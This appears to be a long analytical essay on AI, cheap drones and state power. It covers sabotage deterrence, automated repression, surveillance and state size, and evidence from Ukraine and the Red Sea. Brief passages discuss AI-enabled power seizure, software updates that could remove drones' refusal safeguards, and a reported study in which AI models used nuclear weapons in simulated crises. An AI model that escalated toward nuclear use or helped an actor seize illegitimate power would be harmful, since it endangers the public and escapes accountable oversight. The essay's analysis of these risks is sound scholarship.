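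Timing is harder than in nuclear deterrence, where a state retaliates after an attack it can see. A saboteur has to act on an estimate, before any harm has happened. OpenAI's pretraining began to improve much faster early in 2026, but the company didn't publish the figures until November. Foreign spies may have known sooner, but a government that relied on public information would have learned of it many months late. Sabotage also does little after training ends if the developer has copied the finished model to several sites.

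Even a successful attack may delay a project only briefly, as Stuxnet did in Iran. But a few short delays would be enough for a follower six months behind to catch up without destroying the leader's project.

The historical examples that Hendrycks and colleagues give do little to support their argument. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and the Soviet Union and China both built large arsenals. Cyberattacks are easier to order than nuclear strikes because fewer people die and the attacker can deny responsibility. Bombing a nuclear power's data centre would be much closer to the attacks that governments rejected.

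The leader can also use sabotage to protect its lead. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) finds that when conflict is cheap and the first to attack has a large advantage, each side becomes more willing to attack if it expects the other to. Cheap cyberattacks on AI projects might meet these conditions, and the threat of sabotage could then start a series of attacks instead of preventing a monopoly.

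Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to keep MAIM stable, including clear warnings about how a state would escalate, more openness about what happens in data centres, and building them far from cities. Openness would make a mistaken attack less likely. Distance from cities would save lives in an attack, but the lower expected death toll could also make an attack easier to order.

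## What happens at home when rulers need fewer soldiers

A government whose weapons are too weak to protect it from a stronger state can still use them to defeat opponents at home. In the contest between budgets of 100 and 10, with m = 2 and no fixed cost, the state with the smaller budget wins 1% of the time. If its domestic opponents can raise a budget of only 1, it beats them 99% of the time.

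In most models of state size, governments depend on their people to fund the army and serve in it. AI could weaken both kinds of dependence. Machines can replace soldiers, and if they also replace workers, more of a country's income will go to the owners of capital and land, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out. If a government gets $80 of every $100 in revenue from taxes on wages, a strike by half the workforce costs it $40. If it gets only $20 from those taxes, the same strike costs it $10.

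### Soldiers who can refuse

The case for stronger incumbents starts with how many people it takes to coerce a population. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that even dictators need a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and that dissatisfied supporters can abandon or overthrow their leader.

A ruler therefore has to consider which orders people will obey. In their 2013 model, Levine and Modica assume that officials would like to use the army to collect money for themselves, but that in a real democracy the army is loyal to institutions and won't do it. Disobedience hurts a ruler most when soldiers change sides, as the contest formula shows. The table uses invented numbers, with m = 2 and each person or machine counting as one unit of force.

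| Government's forces | Units for the government | Units for the crowd | Government's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 soldiers, all obey | 1,000 | 500 | 80% |
| 1,000 soldiers, 300 stay at home | 700 | 500 | 66% |
| 1,000 soldiers, 300 change sides | 700 | 800 | 43% |
| 500 soldiers and 500 machines, 150 soldiers change sides | 850 | 650 | 63% |
| 1,000 machines | 1,000 | 500 | 80% |

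Replacing half the soldiers with machines makes the government the likely winner again, even though the remaining soldiers are no more loyal than before. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a 2026 blog post, says robot soldiers may follow orders that human soldiers would balk at. It mentions that rulers have sought such obedience before by recruiting police from a different ethnic group than the people they control, because resentment makes brutality easier. It adds that automated secret police would be hard to bribe.

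But machines obey whoever controls them, and that may not be the ruler. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* names foreign enemies, people at the companies that build the force, and politicians already in office, who could use it for a "self-coup" against the limits on their own power. It refers readers to *Could a Small Group Use AI to Seize Power?* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) on the extent of this danger. A cyberattack could disable an automated army or give the attacker control of it. If there is a 5% chance of losing all 1,000 machines this way, the government's chance of winning falls from 80% to 76%. That is still far better than the 43% it has when 300 soldiers change sides, so a ruler who distrusts the army might accept the risk.

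Engineers could also build police drones to refuse illegal orders, which would restore part of the limit that soldiers once placed on rulers. But anyone who controls the software updates could remove this safeguard from every drone at once, whereas a ruler would have to persuade or replace human police one by one.

### Surveillance and the size of states

A ruler also has to know whom to coerce. Governments already use AI for video surveillance, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that further progress could let them search vast amounts of data for dissenters. The same tools could help catch terrorists, so even a democratic government would have reasons to buy them. In a thought experiment about a possible future, the New Atlantis essay *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* describes governments scanning people's messages and reading habits to find discontent before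 anyone acts on it.

In the model of state size, surveillance works like a fall in the heterogeneity cost, h. The best size is 2√(F/h), so it doubles when h falls to a quarter of its original value. With F = 25, the best size rises from 10 to 20 when h falls from 1 to 0.25.

Surveillance lets a ruler ignore more of people's discontent, though it doesn't make them agree with their government any more. The table assumes that a ruler with good surveillance has to take only a quarter of that discontent into account, while the residents' own h stays at 1. The table leaves out the marginal cost c because it doesn't affect the best size.

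| Cost per person | State of size 10 | State of size 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of government | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Average discontent | 2.5 | 5 |
| Total for residents | 5 | 6.25 |
| Total as the ruler counts it | 3.1 | 2.5 |

The ruler now prefers the larger state, although its residents would be better off in the smaller one. People at the border suffer most, since their discontent doubles from 5 to 10.

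If surveillance has a fixed cost, large states gain a further advantage. Suppose the system costs 11, which raises F to 36. The best state size for the ruler is then 24. In a state smaller than about 8, the system costs more than the ruler saves by ignoring discontent, so the ruler would do better to keep people content.

This use of h is an inference, and its closest support is older work on dictators. *The Economics of Political Borders* (Spolaore, 2012) describes models in which dictators form inefficiently large countries because they care less about what their subjects want. When rulers need broader consent, they can do better with a smaller and more homogeneous state. *On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) concludes that democratisation leads to secessions. If automated coercion made consent less necessary, the models imply that states would become larger again.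 Spolaore also reports that the threat of conflict affects borders more under dictators, so a more hostile world would enlarge them further.

A review of Alesina and Spolaore's work published by the Independent Institute, an American think tank, notes that dictators can't always take more territory, because other dictators want it too. If ten states of size 10 share a line of length 100 and the best size for every ruler doubles to 20, only five rulers can reach it. Surveillance may therefore do more to keep existing states from breaking up than to create larger ones. A region that would once have left might stay because the government can find and arrest the organisers of its independence movement.

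### Limits on automated control

A government's opponents can buy cheap weapons too. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* predicts that governments will find mass protests easier to ignore, but that individual hackers and saboteurs can still disrupt large systems. The New Atlantis argues that weak states could lose control of whole regions to small groups with AI-guided drones, while capable states respond with surveillance and harder borders. But its main examples of what small forces can do are Israeli and Ukrainian operations in June 2025, and few rebel groups could match those countries' intelligence services.

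Sabotage matters because a ruler usually wants something from the territory. A commenter on the blog post argues that no number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the government was willing to kill or expel everyone nearby. Others reply that a government that needs only the mine's output can do without legitimacy.

| How the government secures the mine | Cost | Loss to sabotage | What it keeps |
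|---|---|---|---|
| Services that win residents' cooperation | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Human guards | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Automated guards, saboteurs poorly armed | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Automated guards, saboteurs with cheap drones | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Automated guards make repression the government's better choice, but cheap weapons for the saboteurs make cooperation better again. The example assumes the government won't use mass killing. If it will, the residents' ability to sabotage the mine protects them much less and may even put them in greater danger.

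An automated force still needs people to repair, supply and reprogram it. They can refuse to work, but there are fewer of them to keep loyal. A government with 100 million a year to spend on loyalty can give 1,000 each to 100,000 soldiers or 50,000 each to 2,000 technicians. But a strike by all 2,000 technicians might ground every drone, whereas the government could replace 2,000 missing soldiers fairly easily. The technicians have less power if others can do their jobs, as happened when Palantir took over Google's work on Project Maven. AI that can maintain other AI systems would also weaken them.

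A ruler who relies on AI for all of this also has to trust that it will keep following orders, because few people are left who can check or overrule it.

### Mass armies and political rights

According to a common account of the rise of democracy, rulers gave ordinary people rights because they needed them as soldiers. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* retells this account, in which warfare by armoured horsemen favoured aristocracies and firearms then shifted power towards large numbers of people. If the account is right, an army of machines could remove rulers' reason for granting those rights.

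Alesina, Reich and Riboni (2017), in *Nation-Building, Nationalism and Wars*, model a related bargain. A small elite controls tax revenue and keeps all of it in peacetime. In war it needs soldiers to fight hard, and they fight harder if they have more to lose from defeat. The elite can promise them a share of the loot or provide public services that a conqueror would take away.

Loot motivates a small army well, but each soldier's share shrinks as the army grows, while many people can use the same road or school system. Suppose a war brings in loot of 1,000, and for the same amount the elite could provide schools worth 5 to each soldier. With 100 soldiers, each gets 10 in loot, which motivates them better than schools would. With 1,000 soldiers, each gets only 1, so schools motivate them better. The two are equally valuable to each soldier when the army has 200 soldiers. The paper's model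 has a similar cutoff, at which public services appear and the elite's own income drops.

Armies certainly grew. Alesina and colleagues cite 65,000 French troops on campaign in 1498, 440,000 in 1691 and 700,000 in 1812. France then recruited 8 million soldiers during the First World War. The average share of government spending in Europe that went to defence, courts and police fell from about 60% in 1850–1870 to about 31% in 1920–1938, as governments spent more on transport, education and health.

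The link between mass armies and voting rights is much weaker. French armies grew almost sevenfold between 1498 and 1691, yet Louis XIV ruled as an absolute monarch. Prussia sent about a tenth of its population to war in 1812 and had no elected national parliament. Britain greatly extended the vote in 1867 and 1884 while it relied on volunteers. Its next large extension, in 1918, fits the theory better because it followed two years of conscription, but it also gave the vote to many women, whom the army had not conscripted. A commenter on the blog post similarly objects that pikes and guns had ended the dominance of cavalry by about 1500, centuries before most democracies appeared.

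Elites may also make concessions because they fear revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson emphasise this internal threat. Alesina and colleagues contrast their own account with that work, but say the main motive may vary from case to case. In their model, an elite that no longer needs soldiers goes back to keeping all the taxes, but only because the model includes no voters and no danger of revolution. In a country where people can vote a government out, they could keep their schools even if they lost their military value.

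Schooling may depend more on political pressure than on armies. In *Nation-Building and Education*, Alesina, Giuliano and Reich (2021) present another model, in which the threat of democratisation gives rulers the strongest incentive to make their population more alike, for example through mass primary education. They offer historical episodes and suggestive correlations as support. A ruler whom machines protect from that threat would have less reason to pay for schools, unless the economy needed educated workers.

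*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* gives two other common explanations for the success of democracies. People pay higher taxes more willingly to a state they feel they own. Elections also replace civil wars, because a movement strong enough to win a war can usually win a vote instead. AI could weaken this second advantage by making votes a worse guide to military strength. Suppose a party with 60 supporters defeats one with 40 in an election. If each supporter is worth one soldier and m = 2, the winner would also have a 69% chance of winning a civil war. But if the losing party also controls machines worth 100 soldiers, it would have an 84% chance of winning the war, so it has less reason to accept the election result.

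Another commenter expects politics to differ depending on whether the decisive fighter is a middle-class engineer with an FPV drone or an executive with a frontier model. A government that relies on drone engineers has to keep a large group of skilled people on its side, while one that relies on frontier models needs only a few companies and their best engineers.

### Building the system or renting it

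A government that builds its own automated police depends less on soldiers, who can refuse orders, and power passes to the people who command and program the system. Renting the system from a foreign supplier also reduces the government's dependence on soldiers, but it lets the supplier and the supplier's own government refuse to provide the service.

Suppose two rulers each collect 100 in taxes. Each has to spend 60 on services to keep the population and the police cooperative if the police are human, but only 20 if they are automated. One country can build the automated system for 15, while the other has no engineers or chips and has to rent it.

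| | Human police | Automated, built at home | Automated, rented from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services for residents | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Cost of building | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Payment to the foreign supplier | 0 | 0 | up to 40 |
| Left for the ruler | 40 | 65 | 40 or more |

Residents lose 40 in both automated cases. In the first country, most of that goes to the ruler. In the second, the supplier can take almost all of it, because the ruler would still be slightly better off than with human police.

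The supplier could also threaten to shut the system down during an uprising unless the ruler changed a policy, or it could keep an unpopular but friendly ruler in office. A foreign supplier that objected to a massacre might refuse to take part, but residents can't count on that because the supplier doesn't answer to them. A downloaded model would end the ruler's dependence on the supplier, but it wouldn't restore the power of the ruler's own people to refuse.

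Residents of the country that builds its own system have a better chance of keeping some control. A legislature or court might require several officials to approve the use of force, or let outsiders inspect the software. They would have to act while the government still needs human soldiers, because once the automated force is complete, a ruler who ignores the court has less to fear from soldiers who side with it.

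### Extractive rule

Competition between states can favour governments that treat their people badly. Levine and Modica find in their 2013 model that when outsiders are weak, the states that become hegemons tend to be extractive, with high taxes, well-paid officials and low welfare. The institutions that produce the most military power take more from people than would be best for them.

Officials in the model prefer "jewelry" to "swords", but they need swords to collect the taxes that pay for the jewelry. The model uses "exclusivity" for the share of the state's power that officials can use against taxpayers. This share depends on the state's institutions, and courts and appeals keep it low. Producers respond to higher taxes by working less. The table applies the model's formulas to invented values and ignores any public benefit from state power.

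| Exclusivity | State power | Tax rate | Officials' gain | Producers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 8.9 | 13% | 2.2 | 27.8 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 20% | 5 | 22.5 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 30% | 11.3 | 15.6 |

The state in the middle row is the most powerful, so it has an advantage over the first row's state in a conflict, even though its producers are worse off. State power is lower in the last row because officials there can collect plenty of taxes with fewer swords.

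An army that never refuses an order would raise exclusivity. If a state moved from the middle row to the last one, its officials would gain more than twice as much, but the state would have a quarter less power to use against rivals. Strong rivals might therefore restrain a government that no longer fears its own soldiers. A hegemon that faced only very weak outsiders could extract more and stay safe for a long time.

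The history behind the model offers limited guidance on democracy. In their 2022 paper, Levine and Modica note that peasants never held political power for long in the periods they study, so the choice is only between military and commercial elites. Extractive societies in the model don't always tax more heavily than inclusive ones, because an inclusive society can have equally high taxes if more of the benefit goes to the commercial elite.

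In the 2013 model, the main limit on taxes is that people work less when the state takes more. In the table, output falls from 75 to about 63 as the tax rate rises from 20% to 30%. Machines don't work less when someone taxes their output. If machines produced everything in this example and nobody else could resist, officials would gain most by taking everything.

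## What recent wars show about cheap weapons and military power

If cheap weapons make small polities viable, recent wars should show weaker sides stopping stronger ones with forces they can pay for themselves. If they strengthen incumbents instead, the stronger side should copy the weapons, build more of them and start winning again. A third possibility is that both arsenals grow while the balance between the rivals barely moves, because a price cut that both sides share cancels out in the ratio form of the contest function.

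These outcomes can look alike, because a front line stays put if a small state has found a way to defend itself or if two rivals have copied each other's weapons. To tell the difference, one has to know who paid for the weaker side's weapons and what happened after the stronger side caught up. Hegemony is harder to test, because no war has yet involved an actor that alone controlled the best AI. Ukraine is also the only recent war in which the two sides have used drones by the million, so most of the evidence comes from one case.

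### A front that hardly moves

Russia has about four times Ukraine's population and an economy about ten times as large. In 2025 it seized about 4,830 square kilometres, its largest annual gain since 2022 but less than 1% of Ukraine, according to *Why 2026 Proves Russia Can’t Win on the Battlefield in 2027* (Pape, 2026). In 2026 it took much less. Ukraine's army chief put the year's total at about 1,700 square kilometres by early December, while Russia claimed 6,500, according to *Russia took about 1,700 km² of Ukraine in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026).

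By autumn, observers disagreed about whether Russia was advancing. Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026) found a net Russian loss of 27 square kilometres in October. For November, Smart and Pfarrer (2026), in *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*, cite a net Russian gain of just under 20 square kilometres recorded by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank that maps the front. Костенко (2026), in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*, gives a count in which Ukraine regained 88 square kilometres that month. All these changes are tiny in a country of about 600,000 square kilometres.

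Ukraine's General Staff estimated that 54,400 Russians were killed or seriously wounded in October and 68,104 in November, the highest monthly figure of the war, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November*. Russian troops seized or consolidated about 197 square kilometres in November, with about 350 casualties for each square kilometre, but Ukrainian gains elsewhere offset most of that territory. Russia was recruiting only about 29,000 soldiers a month. These casualty figures come from Russia's enemy, and Ukraine publishes little about its own losses, so they don't show the ratio of Russian to Ukrainian losses.

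Drones cause a large share of the casualties, though the exact share is uncertain. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) gives a Ukrainian count of 302,000 Russian casualties from drones by late October, or about 30,000 a month. If October was an average month for drones, they caused about 55% of that month's casualties. Researchers at RUSI, a British defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60–70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Such figures attribute each loss to the weapon that struck last, but a drone may finish off a vehicle that a mine has stopped, or hit soldiers whom artillery has driven out of a trench.

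*Russia Is Losing In Ukraine. Three Numbers Explain Why* (Axe, 2026) puts the daily figures at 25,000 drones and 2,000 Russian casualties, or about 12 drones per casualty. That rate would use up about 9 million drones a year, close to Ukraine's reported output. If each drone cost $400, the drones would cost $5,000 per casualty, but larger drones cost more, and this figure excludes the cost of pilots.

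Weather also affects how well drones work. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* that Russian troops attacked under fog towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk on 13 November 2026, and the number of soldiers that Ukraine's drone forces reported hitting fell to 437, from 688 the day before. One day proves little, but an attacker that can wait for bad weather can partly counter drones at no cost.

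Ukraine made nearly 5 million drones in 2025, and by mid-2026 it was making them at twice that rate. Russia also expanded its drone supply, first buying Shahed attack drones from Iran and then building its own version. In September 2025 it launched 810 drones at Ukraine in one night. Russia also began using small drones that radio jammers cannot stop because they are controlled through a fibre-optic cable, and Ukraine then did the same.

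The war in Ukraine partly fits the prediction that cheap weapons cancel out when both sides have them, since two enormous arsenals have produced a nearly static front. It also fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which growing forces eventually favour the defender. With 25,000 drones a day on a front of roughly 1,200 kilometres, Ukraine can send about 20 a day to every kilometre, enough to make gathering tanks for a breakthrough very dangerous. But Russia is also defending, since it holds about a fifth of Ukraine, and weapons that make attacks harder protect whoever holds the ground, including an occupier. In October, Ukrainian forces retook or cleared 11 settlements with a combined area of 3.24 square kilometres.

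### Money, parts and intelligence from abroad

Ukraine has relied on outside support to hold off Russia. It could probably afford about $4 billion a year for small drones, but they are only a small part of its expenses. In December 2025, EU leaders agreed to lend it €90 billion over two years, an average of €45 billion a year, which is more than ten times the yearly drone bill. Other countries have also given it air defence missiles, artillery shells and armoured vehicles.

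The drones also depend on foreign parts. China makes 90–98% of the permanent magnets used in drone motors and similar parts, and has tightened export controls on rare earth minerals since 2025, according to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace. Both armies' marginal costs, c, therefore depend partly on Chinese policy.

In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week. That was too short to show how well Ukraine could fight without it, but it showed that an ally can take away part of Ukraine's force. Allies can also influence how Ukraine uses the rest. President Trump asked Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries in September 2026 and again on 10 October. Hill (2026), in *Ukraine Update*, reports an attack on 15 October and then none until 30 October, while repairs raised Russia's fuel output. Hill does not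 show that Trump's request caused the pause, but if it did, the request gave Russia two weeks to make repairs.

In the viability condition, B ≥ F + cT, other countries supply part of Ukraine's budget B and have paid much of the fixed cost F of satellites and intelligence. The war is therefore good evidence that a fairly large state with rich supporters can stop a larger one, but weak evidence that a country of two million could do so alone. The insurgents in the Sahel get less help, but they fight governments far weaker than Russia's.

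The evidence is also hard to use because the war keeps changing. A forecaster who judged by Russia's gains in 2025 would have expected Ukraine to do worse in 2026 than it did, and 2027 could be different again. *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026) estimates an 80–95% chance that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas has run out of strength. Even if that is right, Russia can rebuild its units or put its effort elsewhere. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026* (Bern, 2026) reports that Russia was intensifying its strikes on Kyiv and other cities in early December, with three daytime attacks in a row.

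### How much of this is AI

Most of these drones have a human pilot, so Ukraine's casualty figures mainly show what cheap aircraft, cameras and radios can do. Software has taken over some of the pilots' work, to varying degrees.

| Who does the work | Example | Effect on the need for people |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot steers all the way to the target | An ordinary FPV drone | Each drone needs a pilot while it flies |
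| Software can continue an attack if the link fails | Ukraine's Saker Scout, which recognises 64 categories of military equipment | Jamming stops fewer attacks, but a crew is still involved |
| Software finds and identifies the target | Russia's V2U, with an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer on board | A crew could launch many drones and leave them to it |

Vision of Humanity describes a demonstration in which one operator controlled more than 200 autonomous drones. If this worked in combat, 1,000 operators could fly 200,000 drones at once.

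The published counts of Russian casualties do not separate autonomous attacks from piloted ones, so they can't show whether autonomy has changed the balance. The number of drones in use can't show this either. An army can also use fibre-optic cables to get around jamming without AI. The small models that Gupta and Reddie describe are in use at scale, but that doesn't show how many battles they have decided.

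### Cheap drones against costly interceptors

In November 2023 the Houthis, who rule much of northern Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea. Many of their drones cost an estimated $2,000 to $20,000 each. American destroyers often shot them down with SM-2 missiles, which cost about $2 million, so one interception could cost at least 100 times as much as the drone. By January 2025 the US Navy said it had fired 120 SM-2s and 80 of the larger SM-6s, which cost about $4 million each. Those 200 missiles cost about $560 million in total.

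No Houthi weapon is known to have hit an American warship in that period, but merchant shipowners did not want to rely on the defences and sent ships around Africa instead. According to the International Monetary Fund, trade through the Suez Canal in early 2024 was half what it had been a year earlier. The United States bombed the Houthis from March to May 2025 at a cost of more than $1 billion, then agreed to a truce. In July the Houthis sank two more merchant ships.

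In a larger exchange in June 2025, Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles and about 1,000 drones at Israel in 12 days. Israel reported success rates of 86% against the missiles and 99% against the drones. The attacks killed about 30 people. American forces reportedly helped by firing about 150 THAAD interceptors, perhaps a quarter of the US stock. At about $13 million each, these interceptors cost nearly $2 billion. Yet Iran could not stop Israel and the United States from bombing its nuclear sites, and Israeli aircraft saved interceptors by destroying many of Iran's launchers on the ground.

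Comparing the price of a drone with the price of an interceptor leaves out the value of what the interceptor protects. Suppose an unstopped drone has a 5% chance of doing $200 million of damage. The expected loss is $10 million, so a $2 million missile is worth firing even if the drone cost $2,000. Budgets also matter. A defender who loses $100 for every dollar the attacker spends will go bankrupt with 10 times the attacker's budget, but can continue for a long time with 1,000 times as much.

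A rich defender can still run out of interceptors, because factories need time to make more. If it has 600, makes 50 a month and fires 150 a month, it will run out after six months. An attacker who can keep launching for seven months will then get through, but one who runs out after five will have done little more than cost the defender money.

Defenders have also started to make cheaper interceptors. Interceptors usually cost more than the drones they destroy, but Ukrainian companies now build small drones that cost a few thousand dollars and ram Shahed-type drones costing tens of thousands. On the night of the 810 drones, Ukraine's air force said it had stopped 747 of them, or 92%, by all methods. That still left about 60, and the attack damaged the main government building in Kyiv. A 92% success rate may be enough to protect an army spread over a wide front, but not a few power stations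 that everyone depends on.

These campaigns provide some support for each prediction. The Houthis, a small and poor group, disrupted world trade and survived American bombing, so cheap weapons gave them power they would otherwise have lacked. They could disrupt trade because frightening shipowners takes far less force than defeating a navy. Iran had far more missiles than the Houthis, but its arsenal did not deter enemies who could strike back at its launchers and nuclear sites.

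### Why more force may not mean more power

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes a calculation by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in which 300 advanced autonomous jets fight 950 enemy drones. Each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone. Under Lanchester's square law, the jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 304 left. RAND also estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a cheap robotic fighter. If the same ratio applied to these jets and drones, the drone force would have cost about a third less than the jet force.

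Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, objects to predicting power from such calculations. "Military power is not a simple production function," he writes, meaning that more computing, data and weapons do not reliably get a state more of what it wants from war. The United States had far better weapons than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but did not win either war.

Lindsay starts from the bargaining model of war, in which two sides can divide something peacefully or fight over it. Fighting is costly, so some peaceful division should leave both better off. Whether they find it depends on four things that AI can change simultaneously: each side's power, the costs of war, what each side demands, and how uncertain they are about the other three.

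To see why that matters, suppose A and B dispute something worth 100. A will accept any settlement worth at least its expected share from war minus its costs, and B will give up at most A's expected share plus B's own costs. In the last two cases, A has an AI system that B doesn't know about, which raises A's chance of winning from 60% to 80%.

| Situation | Least A will accept | Most B will give | Is a deal possible? |
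|---|---|---|---|
| War costs each side 20, no secret | 40 | 80 | Yes |
| War costs each side 5, no secret | 55 | 65 | Yes, but with less room |
| War costs each side 20, A has a secret system | 60 | 80 | Yes |
| War costs each side 5, A has a secret system | 75 | 65 | No |

When war is costly, A and B can still reach a deal even if B misjudges A's strength. If machines make war cheaper for both sides, the same mistake leads to war. A could avoid war by revealing its system, but then B might find a countermeasure. Lindsay points out that many uses of military AI depend on surprise, so states will often face this problem.

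Cheap force can also make threats less convincing. A government that sends robots instead of soldiers may be willing to spend money for its aims but not to suffer for them. According to Lindsay, opponents who doubt its resolve may attack civilians to test it, and he cites evidence that militants carried out more attacks on civilians after drone strikes. AI could also give states more to fight about, for example by making Taiwan more important to the United States because of its chip factories.

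The contest models cover some of this, since they let rivals choose what to spend, and some allow for draws or for peace without arms. But they usually assume that everyone knows what arsenals the rivals have and what the prize is worth. The examples in earlier sections also assume that an actor with (B − F)/c units uses them as well as anyone else would. Lindsay's objection is strongest against that last assumption. It is less useful as a forecast, because he concludes that the effects of AI are indeterminate, which is consistent with almost any outcome.

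He argues that AI makes predictions cheaper, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a tank, and that this raises the value of the good data and human judgement needed to use them. He therefore predicts that armies will become more complex and depend more on people who can judge well. Israel's use of the Lavender targeting system in Gaza shows what happens when judgement doesn't keep up. Lavender flagged about 37,000 potential targets, and analysts reportedly spent only 20 seconds on each. At that speed, one person could review them all in about 206 hours. At an hour each, it would take 37,000 hours, or roughly 20 years of full-time work.

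### What it takes to use a new weapon

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that how a military innovation spreads, and so who keeps up, depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers required a lot of both, so few navies adopted them successfully. Suicide bombing cost little but required groups to rethink how they recruited and fought. Newer groups took it up, while older ones such as the Provisional IRA and ETA did not.

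Money is the main obstacle to building a frontier AI system, which favours large incumbents. Small drones cost little, so organisation matters more. An army has to train pilots, repair drones near the front, and tell factories within days when a radio frequency stops working. Horowitz's theory implies that young forces with few habits to unlearn may do this better than large established ones. That would help insurgents and some small polities.

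Ukraine and Russia both reorganised during the war. Ukraine created a separate military branch for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces, which reported hitting more than 20,000 Russian soldiers in November 2026, about 29% of the Russian casualties Ukraine reported that month, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026). Russia set up a drone unit called Rubikon in 2024 to hunt Ukrainian pilots and supply vehicles. Both armies changed under the pressure of war, so they don't show how fast an army at peace would change. RAND's researchers expect the advantage to go to whoever carries out the change best, and they warn the Pentagon against adding expensive features to every cheap robot.

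Economic development also seems to affect military power. In data on hundreds of battles between 1898 and 1987, the side with the higher income per head tended to inflict more casualties for each one it suffered, even after allowing for the numbers of troops, tanks and aircraft. Schooling and culture no longer had a clear effect once income was included, and spending per soldier lost its effect once the other factors were included. In the mid-1930s, Italy spent more on its armed forces than Britain, France or the United States did, but it entered the Second World War with biplanes and 3.5-ton tanks because it lacked the industry to keep up.

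This is probably because richer countries maintain equipment better, train more people to use it and have more experienced managers. If so, buying cheap drones will not make a poor country fight as well as a rich one. But a better casualty ratio does not guarantee victory, since a large poor army can lose more soldiers in every battle and still win the war.

Ukraine doesn't fit this finding well. Russia's income per head is more than twice Ukraine's, so Russia should be fighting better soldier for soldier, but its reported losses suggest that it isn't. This may be because Ukraine receives equipment and intelligence from richer countries. Cheap drones may also have reduced the advantage of having better tanks. One war with uncertain casualty figures isn't enough to separate these explanations, and a pattern that held from 1898 to 1987 may have weakened since.

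### Whether AI could supply the missing skill

AI may provide some of the skills that poorer armies lack. If an army is short of good planners, mechanics and intelligence analysts, capable agents might do much of their work. A model can be copied in minutes, far less time than the years it takes to train a staff officer. A small state with a downloaded model could then get a better staff without first becoming rich, which would weaken the old link between economic development and military performance.

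During the American campaign against Iran in 2026, US forces used the Maven Smart System to analyse satellite images and identify targets, and carried out 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, or one every 48 seconds. Vision of Humanity says the system does in seconds what once took hours or days. Autonomous aircraft have no pilots who need regular practice, so an army could store them for years and test them only occasionally, as it does with missiles.

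But the United States already had some of the world's most experienced planners, as well as the aircraft, satellites and fuel to act on what Maven found. The campaign therefore shows that AI can speed up a capable organisation, but it doesn't show that AI can replace one. The number of strikes also doesn't show whether commanders chose the right targets.

AI still struggles with physical work. Stanford researchers found that AI-powered robots fail at nine in ten everyday tasks, so an AI agent may be able to explain how to repair an engine but still need a mechanic to do it. The repair also requires spare parts, which a poor army may not have.

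Better reasoning can't make up for missing information either. RAND's researchers expect senior commanders to keep setting goals and local units to keep deciding how to reach them, even if AI becomes much more capable. A platoon knows things about the woods in front of it that headquarters doesn't, and headquarters knows about the enemy's reserves. AI can help both, but an enemy with cheap decoys and false radio traffic can still mislead them.

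The hardest decisions are about which risks to take, and the evidence on how AI makes them is worrying. In a 2026 King's College London study, AI models played the leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of them. The models might behave differently in a real crisis, since a simulation has no real victims, but few governments would want to test this.

Russia's losses also suggest that good advice helps little when an organisation won't let people act on it. *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (Rushton, 2026) reports that Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps blames some of the Russian casualties around Dobropillia on fixed deadlines for taking ground. The corps says junior commanders can't change their orders or stop a failing attack. It is describing its enemy, so it may exaggerate. But if it is right, an AI planner could warn a Russian officer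 that the next attack would fail, and the officer would still have to order it.
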